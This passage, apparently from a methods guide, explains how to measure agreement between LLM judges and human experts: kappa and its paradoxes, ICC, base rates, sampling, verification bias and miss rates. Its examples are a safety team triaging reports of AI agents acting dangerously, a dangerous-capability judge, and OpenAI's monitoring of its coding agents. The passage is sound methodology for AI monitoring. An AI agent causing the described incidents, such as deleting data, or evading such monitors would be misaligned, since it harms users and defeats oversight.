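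Weighted kappa penalizes small differences only lightly, so it can be high even when many scores don't match exactly. In *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026), an LLM judge and a panel of five experts scored 135 examples on a five-level scale. Weighted kappa was 0.84, but they gave the same score only two thirds of the time. Nearly all the other scores were one level apart, which is close enough for most purposes. But if cases are escalated at 4, an error between 3 and 4 changes whether a case is escalated.

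Krippendorff's alpha is built in much the same way:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

Krippendorff's alpha works with any number of raters and with missing ratings, so it suits a team whose experts take turns rating. It can be used for categories, ordered scores and numbers, with a different measure of disagreement for each. With squared distances, alpha is also 0.71 for the four incidents.

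Alpha doesn't show who disagrees with whom. If the team put its three experts and the model into one calculation, three of the six pairs of raters would contain only experts. Close agreement within those pairs could hide a model that differed from all three experts. The team should calculate alpha for the experts alone, then compare the model with them separately.

### Numerical scores

For scores on a continuous scale, such as 0 to 100, the usual measure is the intraclass correlation (ICC), which the psychiatrists' study used. It has two main forms:

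consistency ICC = case variance ÷ (case variance + leftover variance)

absolute-agreement ICC = case variance ÷ (case variance + rater variance + leftover variance)

Case variance comes from real differences between the cases. Rater variance comes from one rater scoring higher than another across all cases, and leftover variance is everything else. In the four-incident example, these are 1.67, 0.50 and 0. The consistency ICC is therefore 1.67 ÷ 1.67, or 1.00, and the absolute-agreement ICC is 1.67 ÷ 2.17, or 0.77. Liljequist, Elfving and Roaldsen (2019), in *Intraclass correlation*, advise calculating both, because a consistency ICC above the absolute-agreement ICC is a sign that the raters differ systematically.

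Each form of the ICC has one version for a single rater and another for the average of several raters. *Metric Match* (2026), a paper on the reliability of LLM judges, uses the consistency ICC for averaged ratings throughout. This is the most lenient combination, because averaging raises the figure and the consistency form ignores systematic gaps between raters. A team that will rely on one score from one model needs the single-rater, absolute-agreement version.

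An ICC doesn't measure the size of the errors in points, and it depends on how varied the cases are. If the leftover errors have a standard deviation of 10 points (a variance of 100), the ICC is 0.90 on cases with a variance of 900, but only 0.50 on cases with a variance of 100. A test set that mixes trivial incidents with catastrophes will therefore produce a high ICC even if the model can't separate the cases in between.

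Bland–Altman limits of agreement express the errors in the scale's own units. The analyst subtracts the expert's score from the model's for each case, then calculates:

limits of agreement = mean difference ± 1.96 × standard deviation of the differences

If the differences follow a bell curve, about 95% of them fall between the limits of agreement. In the example, the model is always exactly one point higher, so both limits are +1. The limits don't show whether the model can tell cases apart. If the experts' scores all lie between 45 and 55, a model that gives every case 50 will have narrow limits. A single pair of limits can also fail to show that the difference between the model's and experts' scores changes with severity, so analysts usually plot each difference against the average of the two scores.

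Here are all the results for the four incidents:

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Exact agreement | 0% |
| Cohen's kappa | −0.23 |
| Weighted kappa | 0.71 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | 0.71 |
| Absolute-agreement ICC | 0.77 |
| Consistency ICC | 1.00 |
| Correlation | 1.00 |
| Limits of agreement | +1 to +1 |

A developer could truthfully report any of these measures. Only the limits of agreement show that the model's ratings are exactly one point too high, which someone would need to know to correct them.

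### A judge that ranks well and scores too high

In *FUSE*, Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used several of these measures to check an LLM judge of dangerous capabilities. They tested twelve commercial models on chemical and biological risks, and the judge, GPT-4o-mini, gave two kinds of score from 0 to 100. The defence score measures how well a model resisted automated attempts to get hazardous help over five rounds of conversation, with higher scores being safer. The harm score measures how usable the hazardous content in a response is, with higher scores being worse.

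Three experts in chemical and biological safety independently scored fifty of the conversations and fifty of the responses. They did not see the judge's scores or the models' names.

| Measure | Defence | Harm |
|---|---|---|
| Experts with each other: absolute-agreement ICC | 0.912 | 0.853 |
| Judge with the experts' mean: rank correlation | 0.777 | 0.627 |
| Judge with the experts' mean: ICC | 0.508 | 0.506 |
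| Judge's score minus the experts' mean, on average | +23.8 | +18.4 |
| Limits of agreement | −28 to +75 | −14 to +50 |

Unlike the psychiatrists, these experts shared a clear standard, so the gap between their scores and the judge's is informative. The judge ranked the cases in roughly the same order as the experts but gave much higher scores. By the limits of agreement, it could give anything from 22 to 100 to a conversation that the experts scored 50 for defence. Higher scores mean safer models on the defence scale but more harmful responses on the harm scale, so the judge rated the models as safer under attack than the experts did, but their responses as more harmful.

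The gap also varied with severity. These are the median gaps, grouped by the verdict of most of the experts:

| Experts' verdict | Defence | Harm |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | +3.5 | +31.7 |
| Borderline | +33.2 | +25.5 |
| Unsafe | +46.0 | +2.3 |

These may well be the same failure, though Jin and colleagues describe them as failures in opposite directions. On both scales, the gap is widest where the experts gave low scores, as if the judge scored nearly everything high. Some of this is expected, because a score can't go above 100 and any judge that correlates imperfectly with the experts tends to overrate the cases they score lowest.

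For defence, though, the lowest scores indicate the most dangerous cases. Suppose a company reviews every conversation that the judge scores below 50. The judge would typically give about 76 to an unsafe conversation that the experts scored 30, so nobody would review it.

Subtracting the average gap corrects the scores only if the gap is constant, as in the four-incident example. Taking 23.8 points off every defence score would leave unsafe conversations typically about 22 points too high and make safe ones about 20 points too low. Taking 18.4 points off every harm score would be worse where it matters most, on the unsafe responses, because the judge's scores for them were nearly right and would typically become 16 points too low.

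A curve that lowers some scores more than others can do better. Jin and colleagues fitted one to the experts' harm scores, and the twelve models' averages fell from 69–78 to 52–56. But if the judge scores a textbook answer above a working recipe, a curve that preserves the judge's order won't correct that. The team would also need new expert-scored cases to check the curve, and fifty is a small number to fit one to.

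Differences in how the experts used the scale explain only a little of the gap. One of the three was consistently stricter and never used the top of the harm scale. When Jin and colleagues stretched that expert's harm scores to fill the scale, the experts' ICC rose from 0.853 to 0.907, but the judge's scores were still 15.4 points too high.

Jin and colleagues conclude that the judge can be used to rank models but not to measure absolute risk. That seems fair for defence, where the models' averages range from 60 to nearly 100. It is more doubtful for harm, where all twelve averages lie within 8.6 points of each other and the judge's bias could easily change the ranking. The judge, itself a GPT model, scored responses from GPT models 7.9 points above the average of five other judges, while the difference for the other families was only 1.4 to 2.6 points.

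### "Substantial" agreement

Many papers translate their results into words. The most common scale comes from a 1977 paper by two statisticians, Landis and Koch, who offered no evidence for the cut-offs beyond their own opinion. *Assessing agreement using Cohen’s kappa* prints it beside a version that another statistician, Altman, adapted in 1991:

| Kappa | Landis and Koch | Altman |
|---|---|---|
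| Below 0 | Poor | – |
| 0 to 0.20 | Slight | Poor |
| 0.21 to 0.40 | Fair | Fair |
| 0.41 to 0.60 | Moderate | Moderate |
| 0.61 to 0.80 | Substantial | Good |
| 0.81 to 1.00 | Almost perfect | Very good |

The kappa of 0.44 between the model and an expert and the kappa of 0.56 between experts both count as "moderate" agreement, although the model catches only half as many of an expert's high-risk reports as another expert does. The model that never gave the right severity score has a weighted kappa of 0.71, which counts as "substantial" agreement.

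*Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics*, a guide for medical researchers, advises against labels such as "moderate" and "substantial" because how much agreement is enough depends on the use. An agreement of 0.70 may be enough for the heart rates of recreational runners but not for those of patients. People also apply the scale behind these labels to statistics it wasn't made for, so the same data can get different labels depending on the measure. The labels also don't reflect uncertainty. *A comprehensive guide to study the agreement and reliability* gives the same advice for ordered scores.

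Studies also interpret the ICC on different scales. *Scoring reading parameters*, a study of a reading test, uses a scale on which values from 0.75 to 0.9 are "good". *Systematic CT evaluation of reduction and hardware positioning*, a study of heel fractures, uses one on which values of 0.75 or higher are "excellent". The experts' ICC of 0.853 for harm in FUSE would be good on the first scale and excellent on the second.

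A label for overall agreement can also hide large differences in agreement on individual criteria. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026) tested three LLM judges that assessed how chatbots respond to users with signs of psychosis. Their kappas with the human consensus were 0.75 and 0.68, which the paper calls substantial, and 0.56, which it calls moderate. On the seven individual criteria, such as whether a response validates a delusion, kappa ranged from 0.34 to 1.00.

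Caban calls it a "category error" to evaluate LLM judges by the Landis and Koch scale. He proposes an alpha of at least 0.70 for scoring safety and risk, and at least 0.80 for scores used to decide whether to release a system. These thresholds are stricter, but alpha doesn't account for the consequences of an error, so they can't replace a passing mark based on the intended use.

### How precise the figure is

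A kappa of 0.44 from 100 reports would have been different with another 100. The team can estimate how different by resampling its cases, a method called the bootstrap:

1. Draw 100 reports at random from the original 100, returning each one before the next draw, so that some appear more than once and others not at all.
2. Recalculate kappa for this new set, keeping all the ratings of a report together.
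3. Repeat this a few thousand times and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

For the model in the example, that range runs from 0 to about 0.75. The range is wide because all the agreement on high-risk reports comes from three cases. About one redrawn set in twenty includes none of them, which makes kappa zero. The team can't say from this test whether the model's agreement is "slight" or "substantial".

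Analysts should resample cases, not individual ratings. Three experts who rate 100 reports produce 300 ratings, but a confusing report may mislead all three, so they are not 300 separate pieces of evidence. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had ten LLM judges compare pairs of responses and drew many sets of 100 pairs. For one type of task, treating all 1,000 votes in a set as independent produced a statistically significant winner in 28% of the sets where an analysis by pair did not.

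Near-duplicates cause the same problem. Jin and colleagues found that, because of overlap, their 200 harm questions amounted to 162 different ones. If five of the safety team's reports describe the same incident, the team should resample them as a group.

Resampling cases doesn't show how agreement would change with different experts. Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, compared one LLM judge with two panels that had rated the same 1,600 summaries. The judge's scores correlated at 0.43 to 0.61 with those of three experts, but only at 0.03 to 0.07 with those of five crowdworkers. The crowdworkers' average rating was reliable, so their ratings weren't just noise. They seem to have applied a different standard, and the experts' ratings predicted the crowdworkers' ratings no better than the judge's did. A narrow confidence interval around 0.61 would not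 have revealed this, so a claim of agreement has to include who was on the panel.

### When several models agree

It is tempting to ask three language models instead of experts and treat their agreement as a sign that they are right. That would be reasonable if their errors were unrelated. Hossain and colleagues estimate how many independent judges a group is worth:

effective number = *n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*)

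If *n* judges make errors with an average correlation of *r*, they are equivalent to *n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) independent judges. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right on 91 to 93% of a set of comparisons, but their errors correlated at 0.56, so the three were equivalent to 3 ÷ 2.12, or about 1.4 independent judges. Choosing judges from different companies didn't help, as their errors were about as closely correlated as those of three models from Google. On a second set of comparisons, about safety, the majority vote of the three was right 68% of the time, slightly less often than the average judge (71%).

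In *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery*, Mao (2026) compared agreement among models with agreement among people. Two human annotators and five models judged whether later astronomy papers had answered each of 90 research questions.

| Raters | Kappa |
|---|---|
| The two human annotators | 0.17 |
| Each model with the professional annotator | 0.17 to 0.26 |
| Claude Fable 5 with GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.60 |

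Agreement between the two leading models alone would have suggested that the labels were fairly reliable. The human agreement figure may be unusually low because one annotator was a professional team and the other was a non-expert. Mao blames the categories, which careful readers understood differently. The models apparently shared an interpretation of the categories that differed from the professional annotator's.

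*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) also found that automated judges agreed with each other more than with human labels, even when the judges were different kinds of model. The paper suggests that the judges may all read a rubric literally, miss unwritten conventions, or give top marks too rarely, though its data can't separate these explanations. Any of them could apply to a safety team's rubric. If the experts all know that "external access" excludes the company's test sites but the rubric doesn't mention it, three models could give the same wrong label every time.

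Several judges together can still be better than one. In a study of lung cancer care covered by *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare*, a group of three models reached 90% agreement with experts. The researchers needed the experts' own judgments to measure that agreement.

Disagreement among models is more informative than agreement, because judges that contradict each other can't all match the experts. In *Medical Fine-Tuning Reshapes, Not Reduces, Patient-Facing AI Risk*, Doshi (2026) had three models score the risk in 1,200 answers to patients' questions. Alpha for severity was 0.71 for statements about doses but only 0.19 for mentions of high-risk medicines, so scores for high-risk medicines depend heavily on which model is the judge. Doctors might still disagree with the models about doses, and Doshi had not yet finished comparing the scores with clinicians' ratings.

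## Rare high-risk cases and the base rate

A measure of agreement describes how a model did on one set of cases, and the share of those cases that are high risk can change the result more than the model's skill does. Suppose the safety team's model flags 90% of the reports that the experts call high risk and clears 90% of the rest. The team runs it on two samples of 1,000 reports. It picked the balanced sample from old reports so that half would be high risk:

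| Balanced sample | Model: flagged | Model: cleared | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts: high risk | 450 | 50 | 500 |
| Experts: not high risk | 50 | 450 | 500 |
| Total | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |

The natural sample is simply the next 1,000 reports to arrive, of which 2% are high risk:

| Natural sample | Model: flagged | Model: cleared | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts: high risk | 18 | 2 | 20 |
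| Experts: not high risk | 98 | 882 | 980 |
| Total | 116 | 884 | 1,000 |

The model agrees with the experts on 900 reports in each sample. In the balanced sample, 450 of its 500 flags are correct (90%), but in the natural sample only 18 of 116 are (16%). The model reads reports equally well in both, but harmless reports outnumber dangerous ones by 49 to 1 in the natural sample, so wrongly flagging a tenth of them produces 98 false alarms.

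A program that never flagged anything would agree with the experts on 980 reports in the natural sample, 80 more than the model.

| Measure | Model, balanced | Model, natural | Never flags, natural |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement | 90% | 90% | 98% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.80 | 0.24 | 0 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | 0.80 | 0.21 | −0.01 |
| Correlation | 0.80 | 0.35 | Undefined |
| Flags that are right | 90% | 16% | No flags |

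Kappa falls because chance agreement is 50% in the balanced sample but 87% in the natural one, where the experts and the model both clear most reports. A team that tests only on a balanced sample could publish a kappa of 0.80 for a model whose kappa in daily use is 0.24.

### The kappa paradoxes

In 1990 two medical researchers, Feinstein and Cicchetti, described two apparent problems with kappa. Raters can agree on most cases and still have a low kappa if nearly all the cases fall into one category. Raters who use a label at very different rates can also have a higher kappa than raters who use it at similar rates.

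*Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables* (Shankar and Bangdiwala, 2014) illustrates two paradoxes of kappa with examples of 100 cases each. Two raters who agree on 85 cases have a kappa of 0.70 if they use "yes" and "no" about equally, but 0.32 if one says "yes" to 85 cases and the other to 90. Two raters who agree on 60 cases have a kappa of 0.13 if one says "yes" to 60 cases and the other to 70, but 0.26 if one says "yes" to 60 and the other to 30. Kappa is higher in the last example, even though the raters disagree more about how common "yes" cases are, because they would agree less often by chance and kappa therefore subtracts less.

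When high-risk cases are rare, this can be an advantage. Suppose three models each make 20 errors on the natural sample, so all of them agree with the experts 98% of the time:

| Misses | False alarms | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 0.66 |
| 10 | 10 | 0.49 |
| 20 | 0 | 0 |

The model with the highest kappa flags twice as many reports as the experts do, yet it is the one a safety team would want. *Gwet's AC1 is not a substitute for Cohen's kappa* (Vach and Gerke, 2023) cites earlier research finding that critics had exaggerated kappa's problems, and this example supports that finding.

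More seriously, a low kappa can reflect the sample more than the raters. Erdmann, De Mast and Warrens (2015), in *Some common errors of experimental design, interpretation and inference in agreement studies*, consider raters who correctly classify 95% of positive cases and 95% of negative cases when 1% of cases are positive. Their kappa is only 0.14, which counts as poor on a common scale. By the paper's approximation, raising the base rate by one percentage point would add about 0.12 to kappa, while raising the share of positive cases that raters catch by one point would add only 0.003.

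Kappa also becomes unstable. If two experts mark the same two reports out of 100 as high-risk, their kappa is 1. If one of them marks only one of those reports, it falls to 0.66.

### Two replacements for kappa

Statisticians have proposed measures that stay high when one label dominates. The simplest is the prevalence-adjusted and bias-adjusted kappa (PABAK):

PABAK = 2 × observed agreement − 1

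This is just raw agreement on a different scale, so it can't reveal anything that raw agreement doesn't. Gwet's AC1 has the same form as kappa but a different allowance for chance:

AC1 = (observed agreement − *g*) ÷ (1 − *g*), where *g* = 2 × *m* × (1 − *m*)

Here *m* is the average share of cases that the two raters mark. Gwet assumes that raters guess on only some cases, and he treats an even split between the labels as a sign of guessing. AC1 therefore subtracts very little for chance agreement when raters seldom mark a case. In the natural sample, *m* is 6.8% and *g* is 0.13, while kappa subtracts 0.87.

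Gwet (2002), in *Inter-Rater Reliability*, argues that two raters who each correctly classify 90% of positive cases and 90% of negative cases should get a high score whether the trait is rare or common. These raters agree on 82% of cases at any base rate. When half the cases are positive, kappa and AC1 are both 0.64. When only 1% are positive, kappa falls to 0.07 and AC1 rises to 0.78.

I think a low score is defensible here. When 1% of cases are positive, eleven of every twelve cases a rater marks as positive are actually negative, and the other rater marks only two of those twelve. However good the raters are at their job, that is poor reliability for someone who has to act on the marks.

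The main objection to the replacements is that they can make failure on rare cases look good. Shankar and Bangdiwala prefer a third alternative, the B-statistic, which Bangdiwala devised. It squares the number of cases both raters put under each label, adds these up, and divides by the sum of the products of the raters' totals for each label. On the safety team's samples, all three have the same problem:

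| Measure | Model, balanced | Model, natural | Never flags, natural |
|---|---|---|---|
| PABAK | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.96 |
| AC1 | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.98 |
| B-statistic | 0.81 | 0.90 | 0.98 |

By all three measures, the program that never flags anything agrees with the experts more than the model that finds 18 of the 20 dangerous reports does. In one of Shankar and Bangdiwala's examples, two raters each put five of 100 cases in the rare category but never choose the same one, which gives an AC1 of 0.89 and a kappa of −0.05. Vach and Gerke show that AC1 can be close to 1 even when the raters' decisions have no association at all.

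Researchers who evaluate language models often use these replacements. *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026), a study of AI harms in social media posts, had two people check samples of a model's output, and they judged most of it correct. Kappa was 0.000 on subsets where one of them gave every item the same label. The paper attributes this to the paradox and cites AC1 and raw agreement as evidence of consistently strong reliability. But a kappa of zero is a reasonable sign that evidence is missing here, because an annotator who never marks an error hasn't shown that they can spot one.

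*Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) omits kappa because its validation sets are deliberately skewed. On one of them, two people agreed on 49 of 50 items. With two labels, kappa could be 0.66 if they agreed on one rare case, or 0 if they agreed on none, while PABAK would be 0.96 either way. Reporting the four counts in the two-by-two table of their labels would show which kappa is correct.

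Switching from kappa to AC1 can also produce a better verbal label. *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1*, which Gwet co-wrote, applies the Landis and Koch scale to both measures. For the same diagnoses of personality disorder, a kappa of 0.565 is "moderate" and an AC1 of 0.757 is "substantial". Vach and Gerke object to this use of the scale because AC1 is usually higher than kappa.

### Show each kind of error separately

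No single coefficient can show how a model handles both the rare cases and the common ones. Cicchetti and Feinstein's own remedy for the paradoxes was to report agreement on positive and negative cases separately. Agreement on positive cases is:

positive agreement = 2 × cases both flag ÷ (cases the expert flags + cases the model flags)

This is the same calculation as F1. The team should publish it with sensitivity (the share of high-risk cases that the model flags) and specificity (the share of other cases that it does not flag).

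| Measure | Model, balanced | Model, natural | Never flags, natural |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 90% | 90% | 0% |
| Specificity | 90% | 90% | 100% |
| Positive agreement | 90% | 26% | 0% |
| Negative agreement | 90% | 95% | 99% |

Sensitivity and specificity describe how the model handles high-risk cases and other cases separately, while positive agreement also reflects the false alarms people will have to handle. The program that never flags anything no longer looks good, because its sensitivity is zero.

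*Balanced Accuracy* (2025) recommends choosing LLM judges by the average of sensitivity and specificity. By this measure, the model scores 90% on either sample and the program that never flags anything scores 50%, which is a clear improvement on raw agreement. But the model still scores 90% when five out of six of its flags are wrong. The paper also argues that correcting for chance is irrelevant when the truth is known, but that argument doesn't help a safety team whose only standard is its experts' opinion.

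Errors in the experts' labels distort the results more when high-risk cases are rare. Suppose that 20 reports out of 1,000 are truly dangerous, and that the experts mark all of them plus about ten (1%) of the harmless ones. The model flags 18 of the dangerous reports but only one of the ten that the experts marked by mistake. Its measured sensitivity is 19 out of 30, or 63%, although it catches 90% of the dangerous reports. The same error rate would lower measured sensitivity only to 89% in the balanced sample.

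### A natural sample, an enriched one, or both

A natural sample shows the real base rate and number of false alarms but contains few high-risk cases. At a base rate of 2%, experts have to read about 5,000 reports to find 100 high-risk ones. An enriched sample deliberately includes a higher proportion of high-risk cases than the queue, which saves the experts' time but distorts most of the statistics.

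Erdmann and colleagues illustrate the distortion with a study in which four doctors examined 24 patients, most of whom had respiratory disorders. Kappa for one chest sign was 0.50. If 10% of these patients had the sign but only 1% of the intended population did, kappa in that population would be about 0.10. Erdmann and colleagues criticise several papers that recommend balanced samples for studies using kappa.

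Correcting an enriched sample is easy if the team draws it at random from reports that experts have already labelled. The sample's sensitivity and specificity then apply to the queue too, apart from chance variation, and the share of flags that are right follows from the base rate *b*:

share of flags that are right = sensitivity × *b* ÷ (sensitivity × *b* + (1 − specificity) × (1 − *b*))

For the model, this is 0.018 ÷ (0.018 + 0.098), or 16%, so the team could have predicted the large number of false alarms from the balanced sample.

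Usually nobody has labelled the reports yet, so the team has to look for likely high-risk ones another way, such as with a keyword search. Suppose the search divides 10,000 reports into 1,000 suspicious and 9,000 ordinary ones, and experts label 500 chosen at random from each group. Each labelled suspicious report then represents two reports in the queue, and each labelled ordinary one represents 18.

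| Result | Suspicious | Ordinary | Unweighted total | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High risk, flagged | 78 | 1 | 79 | 174 |
| High risk, missed | 4 | 1 | 5 | 26 |
| Not high risk, flagged | 100 | 25 | 125 | 650 |
| Not high risk, cleared | 318 | 473 | 791 | 9,150 |

Weighting lowers sensitivity from 94% to 87% and the share of flags that are correct from 39% to 21%. The keywords had mostly found dangerous reports that are also easy for the model to detect.

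The weighted sensitivity depends heavily on the two high-risk reports in the ordinary group. The sensitivity would be 96% if the model had caught both and 78% if it had missed both. The team could make the estimate steadier by having experts label more ordinary reports, even though nearly all of them will be harmless.

If it has the resources, the team should use both a natural and an enriched sample. A natural sample of 1,000 reports gives a rough estimate of the base rate and a good estimate of the false alarm rate. An enriched sample provides enough high-risk cases to study the ones the AI misses.

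Enrichment is hard to avoid when cases are very rare. OpenAI estimates that 0.07% to 0.15% of its weekly users have sensitive mental health conversations, according to Becker's Behavioral Health's *OpenAI strengthens ChatGPT mental health guardrails*, so a random sample of 1,000 users would include about one. The company therefore also tests its models on prompts chosen to be high risk. According to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 system card*, the company built these tests around cases that existing models were not yet handling well, and the resulting error rates don't represent average traffic.

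These tests measure a chatbot's responses, but the warning applies equally to risk assessments. If the safety team built its test only from reports its old model got wrong, a new model would probably beat the old one even if it were no better overall.

### When the test cases are too easy

Weighting corrects for the share of high-risk cases in a sample but not for how hard they are to recognize. A model can look better in testing than in use because the test cases are clearer, a problem medical researchers call spectrum bias. Suppose a model catches 98% of blatant high-risk reports and 78% of subtle ones. If 60% of the high-risk reports in the queue are blatant, the model catches 90% of them overall. If 95% of those in the test set are blatant, perhaps because the team chose memorable incidents, it catches 97%. The model would then miss 10% of high-risk reports in use, more than three times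 the 3% it missed in testing.

The choice of harmless cases also matters. A model can easily clear a report about a typing error, but a report about an agent that deleted a folder with permission is harder because it resembles a dangerous case. If all the harmless reports in the test set are trivial, the measured specificity will be too high.

Published cases are a risky source of test material. Erdmann and colleagues discuss a study that used 63 cases from prestigious journals to test how reliably people judge whether a drug caused a bad reaction. They call the study's kappas meaningless for ordinary clinical work, because journals don't publish typical cases. News reports of AI incidents probably also favour dramatic cases.

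Teams can also make a test easier by dropping cases afterward. *Missing values and inconclusive results in diagnostic studies* cites a finding that 40% of studies of one type of heart scan excluded missing or inconclusive results. A language model may decline to rate a report or answer that it isn't sure. Suppose it does this for five of 20 dangerous reports and catches 14 of the other 15. Its sensitivity is 93% if the team drops the five. But if unrated reports go into the queue, the model has caught only 14 of 20, or 70%. If unrated reports go to an investigator instead, the team can count the five as caught, but should also count any harmless unrated reports as false alarms.

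### When experts check only the flags

Once a model is in use, the easiest way to evaluate it is to look at what investigators found, but they investigate only the reports it flags. In the natural sample, they would check 116 reports and find 18 dangerous ones. They would never see the two dangerous reports the model missed, so its sensitivity would appear to be 100%. Its specificity would appear to be zero, because every harmless report they checked was a false alarm. This is called verification bias. Reviewing only the cases where experts and the model disagree is a related mistake.

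The team can address this by also checking unflagged reports, but it needs to check a lot of them. If experts check 100 of the 884 unflagged reports at random, they have a 79% chance of missing both dangerous ones. If they find none, the 884 could still include as many as 24 dangerous reports, at 95% confidence. The model would then have caught only 18 of 42 dangerous reports, or 43%.

A team that plans this check in advance knows each report's chance of selection and can weight the results as it would for an enriched sample. The review also covers methods that estimate the missing labels from the available ones. These methods depend on knowing why the labels are missing, which is hard if experts checked whichever reports stood out to them.

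A different bias can arise if flagged and unflagged reports are checked unequally. For example, flagged reports might get a full investigation with server logs, while one expert skims the unflagged ones. If the expert misses dangerous reports, the model's estimated sensitivity will be too high, though other combinations of errors can make it too low.

OpenAI's monitoring of its own coding agents shows how hard it is to count the cases a monitor misses. IT Brief UK, a technology news site, reports that the monitor covered tens of millions of sessions in five months and raised about 1,000 moderate-severity alerts, which OpenAI's staff reviewed. Many of the alerts came from deliberate tests. The monitor had also flagged every interaction that employees reported separately. Those reports are useful evidence because they don't depend on the monitor to find the cases. But employees report only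 what they notice, and the monitor may also miss behaviour that is hard for people to notice.

### How many high-risk cases are enough

The precision of a sensitivity estimate depends on the number of high-risk cases in the sample, regardless of how many harmless ones it includes. In the natural sample, the model caught 18 of 20 high-risk cases, which gives a 95% confidence interval of 68% to 99% for its sensitivity. In the balanced sample, it caught 450 of 500, which narrows the interval to 87% to 92%.

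A perfect result on a few cases is weak evidence too. If a model truly misses a share *p* of high-risk cases, its chance of catching all of *n* independent cases is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The highest miss rate that is still compatible with a perfect result, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

highest miss rate = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

For 20 cases, that is about 14%. For larger numbers, it is close to 3 ÷ *n*.

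| High-risk cases, none missed | True miss rate could be as high as | Reports needed at a 2% base rate |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 14% | 1,000 |
| 60 | 5% | 3,000 |
| 100 | 3% | 5,000 |
| 300 | 1% | 15,000 |

The team also has to consider how likely a good model is to pass. Suppose it wants to show that the miss rate is below 5%, and plans to use 60 high-risk cases and accept no misses. A model that truly misses 2% would pass only about 30% of the time. A test with 181 cases and up to four misses allowed gives the same assurance, and the same model would pass it about 70% of the time. If the team can't find that many high-risk cases, it should publish the range of plausible miss rates instead of claiming that the model is safe to use.

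### What misses and false alarms cost

Most agreement statistics treat a miss and a false alarm as equally bad. This is also a problem when researchers use language models to select papers for literature reviews. *Has LLM Screening Performance Stalled in Software Engineering Systematic Reviews?* (2026) reports wrongly excluded papers separately, because someone will usually catch an irrelevant paper at the next stage but may never see a relevant one that the model excluded. It notes that models with similar F1 scores can lose very different numbers of relevant papers.

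Suppose the safety team is choosing between its model and a more cautious flagger, both tested on the natural sample:

| | Current model | Model that flags less |
|---|---|---|
| Misses | 2 | 6 |
| False alarms | 98 | 20 |
| Agreement | 90% | 97% |
| Kappa | 0.24 | 0.51 |

Agreement and kappa are both higher for the model that flags less. But that model raises 78 fewer false alarms and misses four more dangerous reports, so the current model is better if a miss does more harm than about 20 false alarms. If a false alarm takes an hour to investigate, the team only has to decide whether missing a dangerous report is worse than losing about 20 hours of work. It can probably decide that without knowing exactly how much harm a miss does.

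Every summary measure weighs misses against false alarms, even if nobody chose the weights on purpose. In the natural sample, one miss lowers the average of sensitivity and specificity as much as 49 false alarms, because there are 49 times as many harmless reports as high-risk ones. That ratio may be about right for a leaked test account but far too low for a deleted customer database. The team should set its own ratio before it sees the results, and perhaps a separate one for the most severe incidents.

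False alarms can also lead to misses, because investigators may start to skim flags when five out of six are wrong. The team should therefore check how often investigators dismiss a flagged report that was dangerous.

### When the base rate changes

The base rate can shift after deployment. A new automated monitor might send in thousands of trivial reports, or a new AI agent might do dangerous things more often than the last one. Even if the model's sensitivity and specificity stay at 90%, its other results will change:

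| Base rate | Kappa | Flags that are right | Misses per 1,000 reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.07 | 4% | 0.5 |
| 2% | 0.24 | 16% | 2 |
| 10% | 0.59 | 50% | 10 |

If dangerous reports become five times as common, kappa more than doubles and the flags become much more reliable, but misses also increase fivefold. A team that watched only kappa would think things were improving.

The team can estimate the current base rate from the share of reports that the model flags:

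base rate = (share flagged + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In the natural sample, the model flags 11.6% of reports, so the estimated base rate is (0.116 − 0.10) ÷ 0.80, or 2%. If the model starts to flag 18%, the formula gives 10%. But the same rise would occur if the base rate stayed at 2% and specificity dropped to 83%, perhaps because the new monitor writes alarming summaries of harmless events. The team would need more investigators if the base rate rose but a better model if specificity fell, and it can find out which happened only by collecting new expert labels.

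Experts have to keep reading some of the reports that the model clears. At 50 random reports a week, they would find about six misses a year if the model performed as it did in the natural sample. At that rate, a serious drop in sensitivity could go unnoticed for months. The team can find misses faster by checking more of the reports that the model nearly flagged, as long as it weights the results to correct for the uneven sampling and still checks some reports that the model scored as low-risk. It should also test the model again whenever the source of the reports changes, because a new agent may be dangerous in ways that none of the old cases covered.

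## Testing whether the model can replace an expert

Whether a sensitivity of 90% is good enough depends partly on who would otherwise do the job. If a new colleague would also miss one dangerous report in ten, the model's misses are no reason to prefer the colleague. To decide whether the model can replace an expert, the team has to compare the two on the same reports and choose how much worse than the expert the model is allowed to be.

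### "No significant difference"

Suppose later investigations show that 20 old reports were dangerous. An expert had caught 16 of them, and the model catches 12. The expert caught six that the model missed, and the model caught two that the expert missed. A standard significance test gives a p-value of 0.29, so a developer could truthfully say that it found no significant difference between the model and the expert. But the 95% confidence interval for the gap runs from 9 percentage points in the model's favour to 49 points in the expert's, so the model may be as good as the expert or far worse.

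A significance test assumes that there is no difference and measures the evidence against that assumption. Twenty reports rarely provide much evidence, so testing very few cases is the easiest way to find no significant difference. With 100,000 reports, even a gap too small to matter could be statistically significant.

Clinical researchers deal with this by stating beforehand what they want to show:

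| Test | What it tries to show | When the model passes |
|---|---|---|
| Superiority | The model is better | The whole interval for the gap favours the model |
| Equivalence | The model is neither much worse nor much better | The whole interval lies within the margin, in both directions |
| Non-inferiority | The model isn't much worse | The interval stays within the margin on the side that favours the expert |

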